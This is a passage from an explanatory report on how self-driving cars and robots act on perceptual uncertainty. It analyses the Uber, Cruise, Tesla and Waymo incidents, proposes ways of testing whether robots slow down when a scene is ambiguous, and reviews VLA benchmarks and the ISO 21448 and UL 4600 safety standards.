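| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

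Uber's system predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a typical goal for its type, such as staying in lane for a vehicle. Whenever the system changed an object's label, it stopped using that object's past positions. It also assigned no goal to unknown objects, so it treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's way. It could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk only after labelling them a pedestrian several times in a row, and it never labelled the woman a pedestrian.

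A label that keeps switching is good evidence that none of the labels is reliable, but the system made no use of this evidence. A tracker that ignored the labels would have had several seconds of position data showing the object moving steadily towards the car's lane. Uber's design even made the car less cautious when it couldn't identify an object, because it assumed the object wouldn't move.

The car would have had just enough room to stop if it had braked as soon as the system first classified the woman as a bicycle, about 48 metres from the point of impact. Uber limited the car's braking to 7 m/s² and let it increase by at most 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, a car travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph) needs about 42 metres to stop.

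The system recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, with about 22 metres left. It then held back its brakes for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, which used up about 19 of the 22 metres. Uber had added this delay because it worried about false alarms, and unnecessary hard braking is dangerous too. But the design also ruled out hard braking when it could only make a collision less severe. Braking at the 7 m/s² limit from the start of the emergency, with no gradual build-up, would have reduced the speed at impact from 39 mph to about 17 mph.

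Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat to handle emergencies. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and the system did not alert her until 0.2 seconds before impact. The NTSB also criticised Uber's safety culture and its decision to remove a second operator from the cars.

The Volvo's factory-installed pedestrian-braking system switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. In Volvo's simulations with the braking system on, the car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so these results are probably a little optimistic.

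Uber later changed its software to keep an object's history when the label changes, and to brake hard even when it can't avoid a collision. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that the new software would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The old system was still changing its label for her then, and kept doing so until 1.2 seconds before impact.

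### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, which was owned by General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then moved off to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it.

In a recall report to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, Cruise said the car moved a second time because its software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. This triggered a fallback that pulled the car out of traffic, when it should have stayed where it was. Exponent, an engineering firm that reviewed the crash for Cruise's lawyers, found that the system tracked the woman only intermittently in the last second before impact. Her feet and lower legs remained in view of a side camera afterwards, but the system didn't classify or track them.

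The important uncertainty was where the woman was. When a car registers an impact just after losing track of a pedestrian in front of it, there is strong reason to suspect that she is underneath. Nothing in the public record shows that the system assigned a probability to this. The car pulled over based on a single label, "side collision", just as a gripper closes with the force for plastic after a classifier outputs "plastic".

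Even slight doubt should have kept the car still. Suppose that dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane. By the threshold for two-way choices, the car should then stay put unless the chance that someone is underneath is below about 1 in 10,000.

Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software to keep them stationary after this kind of collision. It estimated that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, few test programmes would have encountered one.

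### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

A camera blinded by the sun may not show the car ahead at all, so the software can't rely on a low confidence score for that car as a warning. It has to judge whether the image itself is good enough. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras and requires driver supervision, includes a monitor for this. Tesla developed the monitor, which it calls a degradation detection system, when it began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021.

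NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) closed the first stage of an investigation into whether this monitor fails to detect reduced visibility and warn the driver appropriately. The investigation, PE24031, covered an estimated 2.4 million cars and identified nine crashes, including one that killed someone and another that injured someone. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either didn't detect conditions that impaired its cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

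A late warning is almost useless. Suppose a car is approaching a stopped vehicle at 30 m/s, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². The car travels 45 metres before braking and another 64 while slowing down, so the alert has to come at least 3.6 seconds before the car would otherwise hit the vehicle. The driver may need longer if they have been told that the car can handle the conditions. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) quotes a post in which Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions".

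Tesla says it has improved the monitor. It began developing an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though not necessarily prevented them. Tesla has also announced a way of processing camera data that it says eliminates the degradation from glare. When the first stage closed, NHTSA didn't know which cars had the updated monitor or when they had received it.

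NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, in March 2026. In July it sent Tesla 24 requests for information, with answers due by 12 August. It asked for the confidence value at which each alert appears, how long the monitor takes to recognise an obscured view, and how many of its detections were right and wrong. It also asked why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024. NHTSA requested information about updates that reduce false braking in poor visibility, including whether they made the system miss more real hazards.

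The answers would show how this system acts on uncertainty, but they aren't public. As of December 2026, NHTSA has published no decision settling the case, so the defect is still an allegation. Even if NHTSA confirms it, the failure could lie in how the monitor assesses the image, in the threshold for an alert, or in an alert that drivers overlook.

### Waymo in 2025 and 2026

Waymo's recalls are a useful comparison because nobody in the car is supposed to take over. They also show several ways a driving system can mishandle uncertainty.

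#### Slowing down for a flood

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected that the water might be too deep to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed".

Waymo's flooding case is the clearest example of a system that represented its doubt, slowed down because of it, and still did the wrong thing. Slowing down gives a car more time to judge the depth, but it then has to stop unless it can rule out deep water. Driving slowly into a flood is a compromise between crossing shallow water and stopping for deep water, and it suits neither situation. Waymo's interim remedy was to keep its cars away from higher-speed roads at times and places with a greater risk of flooding, which avoids the decision without correcting it.

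#### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones 13 times in April and May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which again gives Waymo's account. In six cases in Phoenix, the cars didn't recognise ramp closure signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo attributes those seven entries to the cars giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone".

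Because of that "and/or", we can't tell from the record whether perception or planning failed in the Bay Area. If the cars didn't recognise the closure, they need better perception. If they recognised it but treated some other hazard as worse, they assigned the wrong losses to the two, and better perception would make no difference. The cars may also have detected every cone without concluding that the cones closed the lane, since a robot can be certain about each object and still be wrong about what they mean together.

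Waymo's software update addressed both explanations. It also made the cars slow down when they detect that they *may* be in a construction zone, so their uncertainty directly affects their speed. Every driverless Waymo had the update by 29 June.

Waymo's cars kept entering closed lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The last three came after another update on 6 November meant to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. The next day, a Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. California then banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

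Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, quotes the official description of the newer incidents, "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which again covers both perception and planning. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a remedy.

The November recall covered 4,488 cars, and the construction-zone recall filed in July covered 3,871. The numbers differ because the recalls cover different software and the fleet has grown. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that mistakenly gave the July figure for November.

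| Action | Date | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Recall over school buses (25E084) | December 2025 | 3,067 |
| Recall over flooded roads (26E026) | May 2026 | 3,791 |
| Recall over construction zones (26E035) | July 2026 | 3,871 |
| Recall over closed freeway lanes (26E086) | November 2026 | 4,488 |
| Query into the school bus remedy (RQ26006) | November 2026 | 2,895 |

#### An officer out of view

Waymo's other November recall concerned intersections where police direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers says the general fault was that the cars did not stay stopped for hand signals.

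An officer's instruction to stop still applies when a van blocks the car's view of the officer. It isn't clear from the public descriptions how the software handled losing sight of the officer, but it may have discarded the instruction when it stopped tracking the officer. That would resemble the loss of history in Tempe. A car that maintained a belief about the officer's current instruction would stay stopped, or at least become less certain gradually. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

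#### School buses

In autumn 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly stopped for school buses and then drove on while the buses' lights were still flashing or their stop arms were still out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes this to a software release in August 2025 that changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After the release, some cars wrongly determined that they were blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. They moved off to clear the way because Waymo designs its cars to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses.

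The cars had stopped or were stopping for the bus, so perceiving it was not the main problem. They were uncertain about what the bus driver wanted them to do. The possible losses were again very unequal, since wrongly staying put would delay a bus briefly and wrongly moving off could kill a child. Waymo's fix gave staying stopped priority over clearing the way, so the cars no longer had to judge correctly whether they were blocking anyone.

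Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November 2025 and reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions. But The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that NHTSA began examining the fix on 6 November 2026 because most of the known incidents had happened after the cars received it.

The remedy may still have reduced incidents. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, and nearly a year passed between the fix and the query. If the fix had cut incidents from nine a month to three, there would still have been about 18 before it and 35 after it. To judge the fix, NHTSA will need incident rates adjusted for how often the cars met school buses.

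Some later violations may have had a different cause. In the Austin case of January 2026, a remote assistant gave the wrong answer to the car's query about the bus, an error that no change to the car's predictions would have prevented. The NTSB is investigating that incident and others in the same school district but hasn't yet determined the cause.

#### A child near parked cars

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck and injured a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation, noting that the crash happened at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby.

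A car that can't see behind a double-parked vehicle can still drive slowly enough to stop if a child steps out. With half a second to react and braking of 7 m/s², it needs about 14.5 metres to stop from 25 mph and 3.7 metres from 10 mph. Investigators can therefore check whether the car had slowed before the child appeared, as well as how soon it braked afterwards, because a car can brake promptly and still have been going too fast for what it couldn't see.

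### Robots outside traffic

In November 2023, a technician was checking the sensor of an industrial robot at a vegetable-packing plant in South Korea when the robot grabbed him and crushed him against a conveyor belt. News reports around the world said that the robot had misidentified him as a box of peppers.

Police gave a different account to the Associated Press a few days later. They described the robot as a simple machine for lifting boxes onto pallets, without advanced AI. One officer said that security footage showed the man moving close to the robot with a box in his hands, and that this had probably triggered it. The officer rejected the idea that the robot had confused a person with a box.

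These are early police statements, not a technical investigation, but they cast doubt on the popular version, in which the robot mistook a person for a box. A machine that only registers whether something is at the pick-up point can't make that mistake, because it doesn't distinguish between people and boxes. It needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on recognition, such as a power cut-off that the technician locks before stepping within reach. The case is weak evidence about perceptual uncertainty and better evidence that a robot may represent far less than the headlines suggest.

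Few accidents with newer robots have been documented. In November 2025, a former head of product safety at Figure AI, which makes humanoid robots, sued the company for dismissing him. He alleged that a malfunctioning robot had cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure denied his claims. The allegation suggests how much damage such a robot could do, but it doesn't identify a perception error.

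### What accident records leave out

Accidents can show how a design fails but not how often, because nobody writes a report when a robot slows down for a shadow and nothing happens. Suppose a fleet of self-driving cars encounters 10,000 ambiguous scenes. It responds cautiously in 9,900 of them without harm, ignores its uncertainty in the other 100, and crashes in ten of those. Every accident report will describe a car that ignored its uncertainty, even though the fleet handled 99% of the scenes well.

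Calculating a crash rate requires knowing how many miles were driven, and Waymo has published the best-known figure. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles. This is strong evidence that the cars are safer overall, and it is important context for Waymo's recalls.

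The figure is much weaker evidence that they handle doubt well. Robots don't get drunk or look at their phones, which could account for much of the difference. The closed-lane entries and the 12 school bus citations involved no reported injuries, so they don't affect the figure. Very rare failures are also hard to find in it. At the rate Cruise estimated for collisions like the one in San Francisco, 270 million miles would include between 3 and 27 of them.

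Most of the evidence also comes from the companies. The Tempe timeline exists because Uber handed over its data and the NTSB published it. Waymo wrote the descriptions in its recall reports, and the forms for the construction zones, the floods and the school buses all leave the cause blank. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and NHTSA thinks some may be missing as a result. Waymo filed a detailed account of the San Francisco blackout, but the numbers of requests and operators are still unknown.

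None of these accidents is known to have involved a VLA. Uber's system had separate stages for labelling objects, predicting their paths and braking, so investigators could find where the uncertainty was lost. A VLA may have no such stages. After an accident, its log might contain only the images, the instruction and the movements. Investigators would then have to probe the network or rerun it with altered images to learn whether it had detected the hazard. Makers of VLA robots could help investigators by recording the network's internal vectors and any monitor's scores, at least for the last few seconds before a collision.

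### The answers side by side

| Case | What was uncertain | Did the system represent the doubt? | Did doubt change the motion? | What investigators established |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | What the object was and where it was going | Only as a label that kept changing | No, until 1.2 seconds before impact, and then braking was held back | The sequence of labels, the lost history, the braking delay and the operator's distraction |
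| Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | Where the woman was after the impact | No sign of it in the public record | No, the car pulled over | A wrong collision type led to the pull-over (Cruise's recall report and Exponent's review) |
| Tesla, nine crashes | Whether the cameras could see the road | A monitor existed but allegedly missed the problem or reacted late | Unknown | Late or missing alerts in the crashes reviewed, with no final decision on a defect |
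| Waymo, flooded road, 2026 | Whether the water was too deep | Yes | Yes, the car slowed but didn't stop | Waymo's own account only |
| Waymo, closed freeway lanes, 2026 | Whether the lane was closed | Unknown before the July recall, partly afterwards | Unknown in the individual incidents | The entries, but not whether perception or planning failed in most of them |
| Waymo, officer out of view, 2026 | Whether the officer's instruction still applied | Unknown | Unknown | A collision after something blocked the view of the officer |
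| Waymo, school buses, 2025 | Whether the car was blocking a priority vehicle | Unknown | No, the car acted on a wrong conclusion | A faulty prediction, by Waymo's account, with later incidents still under investigation |
| Waymo, Santa Monica, 2026 | Whether a child was out of view | Unknown | Unknown | The collision and its surroundings, with the investigation open |
| Packing robot, South Korea, 2023 | Possibly nothing that the robot could represent | Probably not | No sign of it | Early police statements that contradict the story of a man mistaken for a box |

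## How can one test whether a robot acts on its uncertainty?

A robot's success rate doesn't show whether it acts on its uncertainty. Suppose a reckless robot and a careful one each have to clear 100 tumblers, ten of which are glass but look like plastic. The reckless robot grips everything fast, breaks the ten glasses and clears the other 90. The careful robot grips everything slowly and breaks nothing, but runs out of time with ten tumblers left. Both score 90%. With the earlier penalties of 20 for a broken glass and 1 for a slow grip, the reckless robot's total is 200 and the careful robot's is 90, plus any penalty for the ten tumblers it leaves on the table.

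A reckless robot can also pass a test by luck. Tests on real robots often consist of 20 attempts, and a robot that breaks a glass in 5% of attempts has a 36% chance of breaking none in 20.

*Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (Yu and Qiu, 2026) tested each model 20 times on each task, using a cheap real arm. SmolVLA succeeded in 26 of its 80 attempts, and ACT, a policy trained by imitation without vision-language pretraining, succeeded in 27. But in 52 of its 53 failures, ACT carried on from a wrong assumption about the scene, for example by moving to the box after failing to grasp the object. SmolVLA did so in 38 of 54. This difference cannot be seen from the success rates, which are almost identical.

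### A test with stepped ambiguity

A better test increases one kind of doubt in steps and records how the robot moves. At the dinner table, a tester could vary

- occlusion, by sliding a jug until it hides 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or all of a glass
- distance, by adding random errors to the depth readings, with a standard deviation of 0, 1, 2 or 3 centimetres
- look-alikes, by using several designs of tumbler, with a known share of each design made of glass

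The robot must have had a chance to learn those shares, or the test will only measure its guesses. The tester keeps everything else fixed, including the lighting, the other objects, the instruction and the arm's starting position. The tester also needs several attempts per scene, because a flow-based policy can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next from the same start.

When the jug hides everything behind it, the tester should leave out the glass in some of the scenes. The picture is the same with or without the glass, so the robot should be equally careful in both cases until it has looked behind the jug. If it is careful only when the glass is there, it is detecting the glass from some other clue, such as a reflection on the table.

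In each attempt, the tester records the hand's speed, its smallest distance from the glass, the grip force, the number of extra looks, the number of help requests and the total cost. Any single measure could be misleading. For example, a robot that takes another look may then be right to move at full speed.

Decision theory predicts that a robot choosing between a fast and a slow grip should switch abruptly when the chance of glass passes 5%. It should respond gradually to uncertainty about distance. With the earlier penalties for slowing down too early or too late, the hand should start to slow 1.6 centimetres sooner for each extra centimetre of standard deviation. A robot that always leaves the same margin isn't responding to its current uncertainty.

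#### Two controls

The first control is an equally large disturbance that doesn't matter for the task. If the jug hides 2,000 pixels of the glass, the tester hides 2,000 pixels of a fruit bowl at the far end of the table. A robot that slows down just as much for the fruit bowl is responding to unusual pictures in general. The two disturbances may still affect the network differently, so the tester could resize the patch until both change the image encoder's output equally.

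The other control is a robot that runs the same policy with all its speeds reduced by the same proportion, so that it takes as long on average as the robot under test. If this robot breaks just as few glasses, the robot under test gains nothing by varying its speed.

The table shows the expected cost per tumbler for five simple robots, using the earlier costs and assuming that a look is perfectly reliable and costs 0.2. The percentages are the chances that the tumbler is glass. In the last column, the tumbler is certainly plastic, but something irrelevant in the picture has changed.

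| Robot | 0% | 2% | 10% | 50% | 0%, irrelevant change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always grips fast | 0 | 0.4 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Always grips slowly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Slows for anything unusual | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Slows when glass is more than 5% likely | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Looks again when that lowers the cost | 0 | 0.22 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |

Without the last column, the robot that slows for anything unusual would seem to be responding to doubt about the glass. A robot acts on its uncertainty if it becomes more careful as the relevant ambiguity grows, hardly reacts to the irrelevant change, and has a lower total loss than its uniformly slower copy. The loss matters because a damaged image may also slow a policy simply by making it hesitate.

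A tester could also keep the picture the same and tell the robot that every tumbler is plastic. If it then grips fast, its earlier caution came from doubt about the material. This test only works with a policy that follows such instructions, which many VLAs don't do reliably.

Removing the target or freezing the camera tests only the extremes of this scale. Most doubts at a dinner table lie somewhere in between.

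### How many attempts are enough?

Breakages are a poor measure of a fairly safe robot because they are rare. If the robot fails with probability f, the chance of n attempts without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence after 300 clean attempts is the one that solves

(1 − f)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives f ≈ 1%. So 300 attempts without a broken glass show only that the robot breaks fewer than about one in a hundred. At that rate, a robot that clears 20 glasses a night would break one every five days. A single breakage in the 300 attempts would raise the bound to 1.6%.

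After n attempts without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is approximately 3/n. This approximation is slightly too high for small tests: for 20 attempts it gives 15%, while the exact bound is 14%. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 attempts without a failure, or six weeks of continuous testing at two minutes per attempt.

The bound also applies only to scenes like those in the test. If one table in a hundred has a hidden glass, 300 ordinary tables will include about three. A tester who runs all 300 attempts with hidden glasses gets a bound of 1% for those scenes. If the one-in-a-hundred estimate is right, hidden glasses cause failures at no more than 0.01% of all tables.

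Measuring speed and clearance takes far fewer attempts, because every attempt produces a measurement. Suppose a tester runs each scene with and without the ambiguity, and the difference in speed has a standard deviation of 3 cm/s. With 36 pairs, the standard error of the average difference is 0.5 cm/s, so an average slowdown of 2 cm/s would be easy to distinguish from chance. An afternoon of testing can therefore show whether a robot slows down when a scene is ambiguous, but not whether it slows down enough to prevent rare accidents.

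### Following a disturbance through the robot

If a robot fails the stepped test, measurements inside the network may show where information about uncertainty was lost. In *Beyond Task Success* (September 2026), Lee and Zhang tried this with ten sensing problems, including low light, motion blur, missing frames and delays. Their main system was DINO-WM, not a VLA. It predicts how its internal representation of the scene will change under a series of actions. A planner then ranks possible series of actions by how close their predicted results are to a picture of the goal.

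They ran 50 simulated drawer tasks with clean and degraded pictures and measured

- how much the degradation changed the internal representation, relative to one normal step of movement
- how much of that change remained in the predicted future
- how the plan that was best with clean pictures ranked among the same 300 plans with degraded ones
- whether the robot completed the task

Large changes to the representation often faded in the prediction. Overexposure changed the representation by 2.2 normal steps, but only 8% of that change remained in the prediction, and the best plan typically still ranked first. Replacing the latest picture with the previous one changed the representation by only 0.8 steps, but 57% of that change remained, and the best plan typically fell to 19th. Replacing an older picture changed the representation just as much but barely affected the prediction, so the robot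 depended heavily on a fresh picture.

Task success didn't follow the same order. It was 60% with clean pictures, 50% with overexposure and 66% with a delay of ten steps, although the delay had typically pushed the best plan down to about 90th place. The apparent gain from the delay amounts to three tasks. None of these differences is reliable, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero in all ten conditions.

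The size of the errors is more informative. Lee and Zhang looked at the 30 tasks that the robot solved with clean pictures, each under five visual and five timing problems. The final error grew in 85 of 150 visual cases and 79 of 150 timing cases, but it grew by at least 4 centimetres in 32 visual cases and only 3 timing cases. Bad pictures mostly caused occasional large errors. An average would partly hide these errors, which matter most for a glass near the edge of a table.

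The study measures sensitivity to bad pictures, which isn't the same as doubt. The planner ranks plans only by how close they should get to the goal, so a different ranking doesn't mean a more careful plan. The method would still be useful in the stepped test. For example, if hiding the glass changes the representation but not the prediction, a designer knows which part to work on.

### A benchmark full of hidden objects

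*MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (Guru, Argus and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark that tests policies in scenes that should cause a lot of uncertainty. It has eight tasks in 1,009 simulated rooms, and the policies had not been trained on those tasks. The table shows success rates on four of the tasks. DreamZero is a world action model, which predicts future images as well as movements, and the others are VLAs.

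| Policy | Target among clutter | Target under other objects | Target in a drawer | Ball under one of two mugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 2.8% | 2.8% | 0% | 0% |
| π0-FAST | 8.2% | 6.9% | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 14.1% | 11.3% | 0% | 0.3% |
| MolmoAct2 | 17.2% | 14.0% | 0% | 0% |
| DreamZero | 18.0% | 13.8% | 0% | 0.3% |

Guru and colleagues kept only scenes that a planner with full information could complete. In the clutter task, success fell by more than half when at least five other objects were near the target. A sample of 200 scenes suggests that nearly all of the drop came from approaching or grasping the wrong object. Success rates can't show whether the policies were unsure which object was meant and guessed, or were confidently wrong.

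The scoring also gives no credit for caution. A policy has about 20 seconds to pick up the target, and any other outcome counts as a failure, so a robot that stops to ask which object is meant scores the same as one that knocks the glasses onto the floor. The benchmark would be a good starting point for the stepped test because the number of nearby objects already forms a scale. A tester would have to add measures of speed, clearance and contact.

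In the task with two mugs, the success rate alone doesn't show whether the robot chose the wrong mug or failed to grasp the right one. The mugs drop in plain view, one of them over a ball, and the robot has to lift the mug that covers the ball. The policies in the table have no memory, so Guru and colleagues also tried a system in which a VLM, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, chose a mug and a separate policy grasped it. This system succeeded in 28% of attempts, compared with 17% when the same grasping policy was given a random mug. A random choice is right half the time, so the grasp itself must have worked in about 35% of attempts. The VLM therefore probably chose the right mug about 80% of the time, and most of the failures were bad grasps.

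Three of their other results matter for anyone designing a test:

- π0.5, MolmoAct2 and DreamZero all succeeded in the same 38 of 1,000 clutter scenes, compared with 5.5 expected if their successes were independent. Some scenes are simply easier, so a test should compare each scene with an altered version of itself.
- VLMs were poor judges of what had happened in a video. The best one sorted attempts into five outcomes with an average accuracy of 52%, so a tester should measure contact and force directly.
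- The five policies ranked in the same order in simulation and in 295 real attempts, with a correlation of 0.79. Five policies are too few to estimate that correlation well.

### What ISO 21448 and UL 4600 require

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), gives carmakers a standard for hazards that arise when a working system can't perceive its surroundings correctly or makes a bad decision. A typical case would be a camera that misses a stopped car in low sun. The standard applies explicitly to machine learning.

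A developer has to identify the conditions that can trigger such hazards, reduce the risk, test the car in known dangerous scenarios, and estimate the remaining risk from unknown ones. The developer also has to keep monitoring the cars after release. The standard also covers remote assistance where it can lead to hazards, as it did when a remote assistant gave a Waymo car the wrong answer about a school bus.

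The standard describes driving as sensing, planning and acting, and has separate requirements for verifying each. An end-to-end model such as a VLA may have no separate stages to verify, so these requirements fit it badly. The requirements for the complete system fit better. The stepped test could provide some of the evidence for them, because it varies a triggering condition and measures what the whole robot does.

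The first edition, from June 2022, is still current, though ISO has marked it for revision. The second edition was a working draft in July 2026 and has the same published scope. Both cover only road vehicles, so neither applies to a table-clearing robot.

UL 4600 instead sets out how to build and assess a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a product is acceptably safe. The current third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers vehicles that operate without human supervision and explicitly includes operation with incomplete or misleading sensor data. The developer has to argue that the risk is acceptable, but doesn't have to make the vehicle work in every situation.

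A developer who excludes a difficult condition must still show what the robot will do if that condition occurs. In an example from UL, a developer rules out driving in snow but must show that the car can stop safely if snow falls unexpectedly, and that this will happen rarely enough. Similarly, the maker of a table-clearing robot could exclude crystal glasses, but would have to show what the robot does when a guest puts one on the table. The robot's response depends on whether it detects that the glass might be crystal.

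UL 4600 allows different kinds of evidence, so a VLA developer could include results from the stepped test. But it doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, and it doesn't cover the specific job a product does, such as delivering fragile cargo, or whether a human supervisor is effective. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, an April 2026 paper, describes ISO 21448 as insufficient by itself for higher levels of automation and presents UL 4600 as one of the standards that fill the gap.

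*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) provides safety-case templates for arguing that a car driven by a VLA rejects dangerous instructions and follows safe ones. Its analysis of one such system, SimLingo, lists correct processing of camera data as a function to protect, but the new templates are about instructions. A developer would need a similar argument for what the car does when it can't tell what is ahead.

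### What makers disclosed in 2026

In *When and How Severely*, Nvidia researchers Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested how Alpamayo R1, the company's 10-billion-parameter VLA driving model, handles degraded images. They ran it on 1,996 recorded drives with eight disturbances, including noise, fog and darkness. They note that automotive safety standards don't yet cover VLA planners and use ISO 21448 as the nearest available framework.

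On average, the error in the planned path stayed within 15% of its normal value up to a noise level of 50. At stop signals, it stayed within that limit up to 70, the highest level tested, but only 56% of resamples of the drives gave that result. The model also writes an explanation of each plan. Priyadershi and Frtunikj took the cases in which a disturbance changed this explanation and grouped them by how far the path moved. Although the model tolerated more noise at stop signals, 11.8% of these cases there fell into the two most severe groups, compared with 2.9% for keeping in lane.

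Their measures can't show whether the model became more careful, and may count caution as error. They compared each path with the recorded drive and with the model's own plan for a clean picture. A car that drives at 8 m/s instead of 10 because of fog will be 10 metres behind after five seconds, which looks like a large error even if slowing down was right. For each case they recorded two measures of the path and two of the explanation, but none of the model's confidence.

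A changed explanation was a strong sign of trouble, since the path moved 5.3 times as far on average when the explanation changed as when it didn't. But a car on the road has no clean copy of a foggy picture to compare it with, so it can't use such a change as a warning.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) evaluated its own model, MolmoAct2, in MolmoSpaces-CommonSense and published the poor results. They are useful because they show how the model handles hidden objects, but they don't show whether it hesitated before it grasped the wrong thing.

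Google DeepMind released two generations of robot models in 2026. In July, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) emphasised whole-body control, dexterity and teamwork. In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) described the next generation as more dexterous, reliable and safe. A general gain in reliability doesn't show whether a robot acts differently when it is in doubt, because better perception alone could produce that gain.

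According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, DeepMind's ASIMOV-2.0 safety benchmark tests whether models understand the risk of injury, obey limits such as a maximum force, and notice danger developing in a video. Every major model tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, broke such limits at least 30% of the time when it also had to reason about physics and pictures. Those models date from 2025. DeepMind added another test, ASIMOV-Agentic, with Gemini Robotics 2.

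Obeying a limit is different from handling doubt about whether it applies. A robot could refuse to lift anything it believes weighs more than 2 kilograms, and still pick up a 3-kilogram pan because it was wrongly certain that the pan weighed 1 kilogram.
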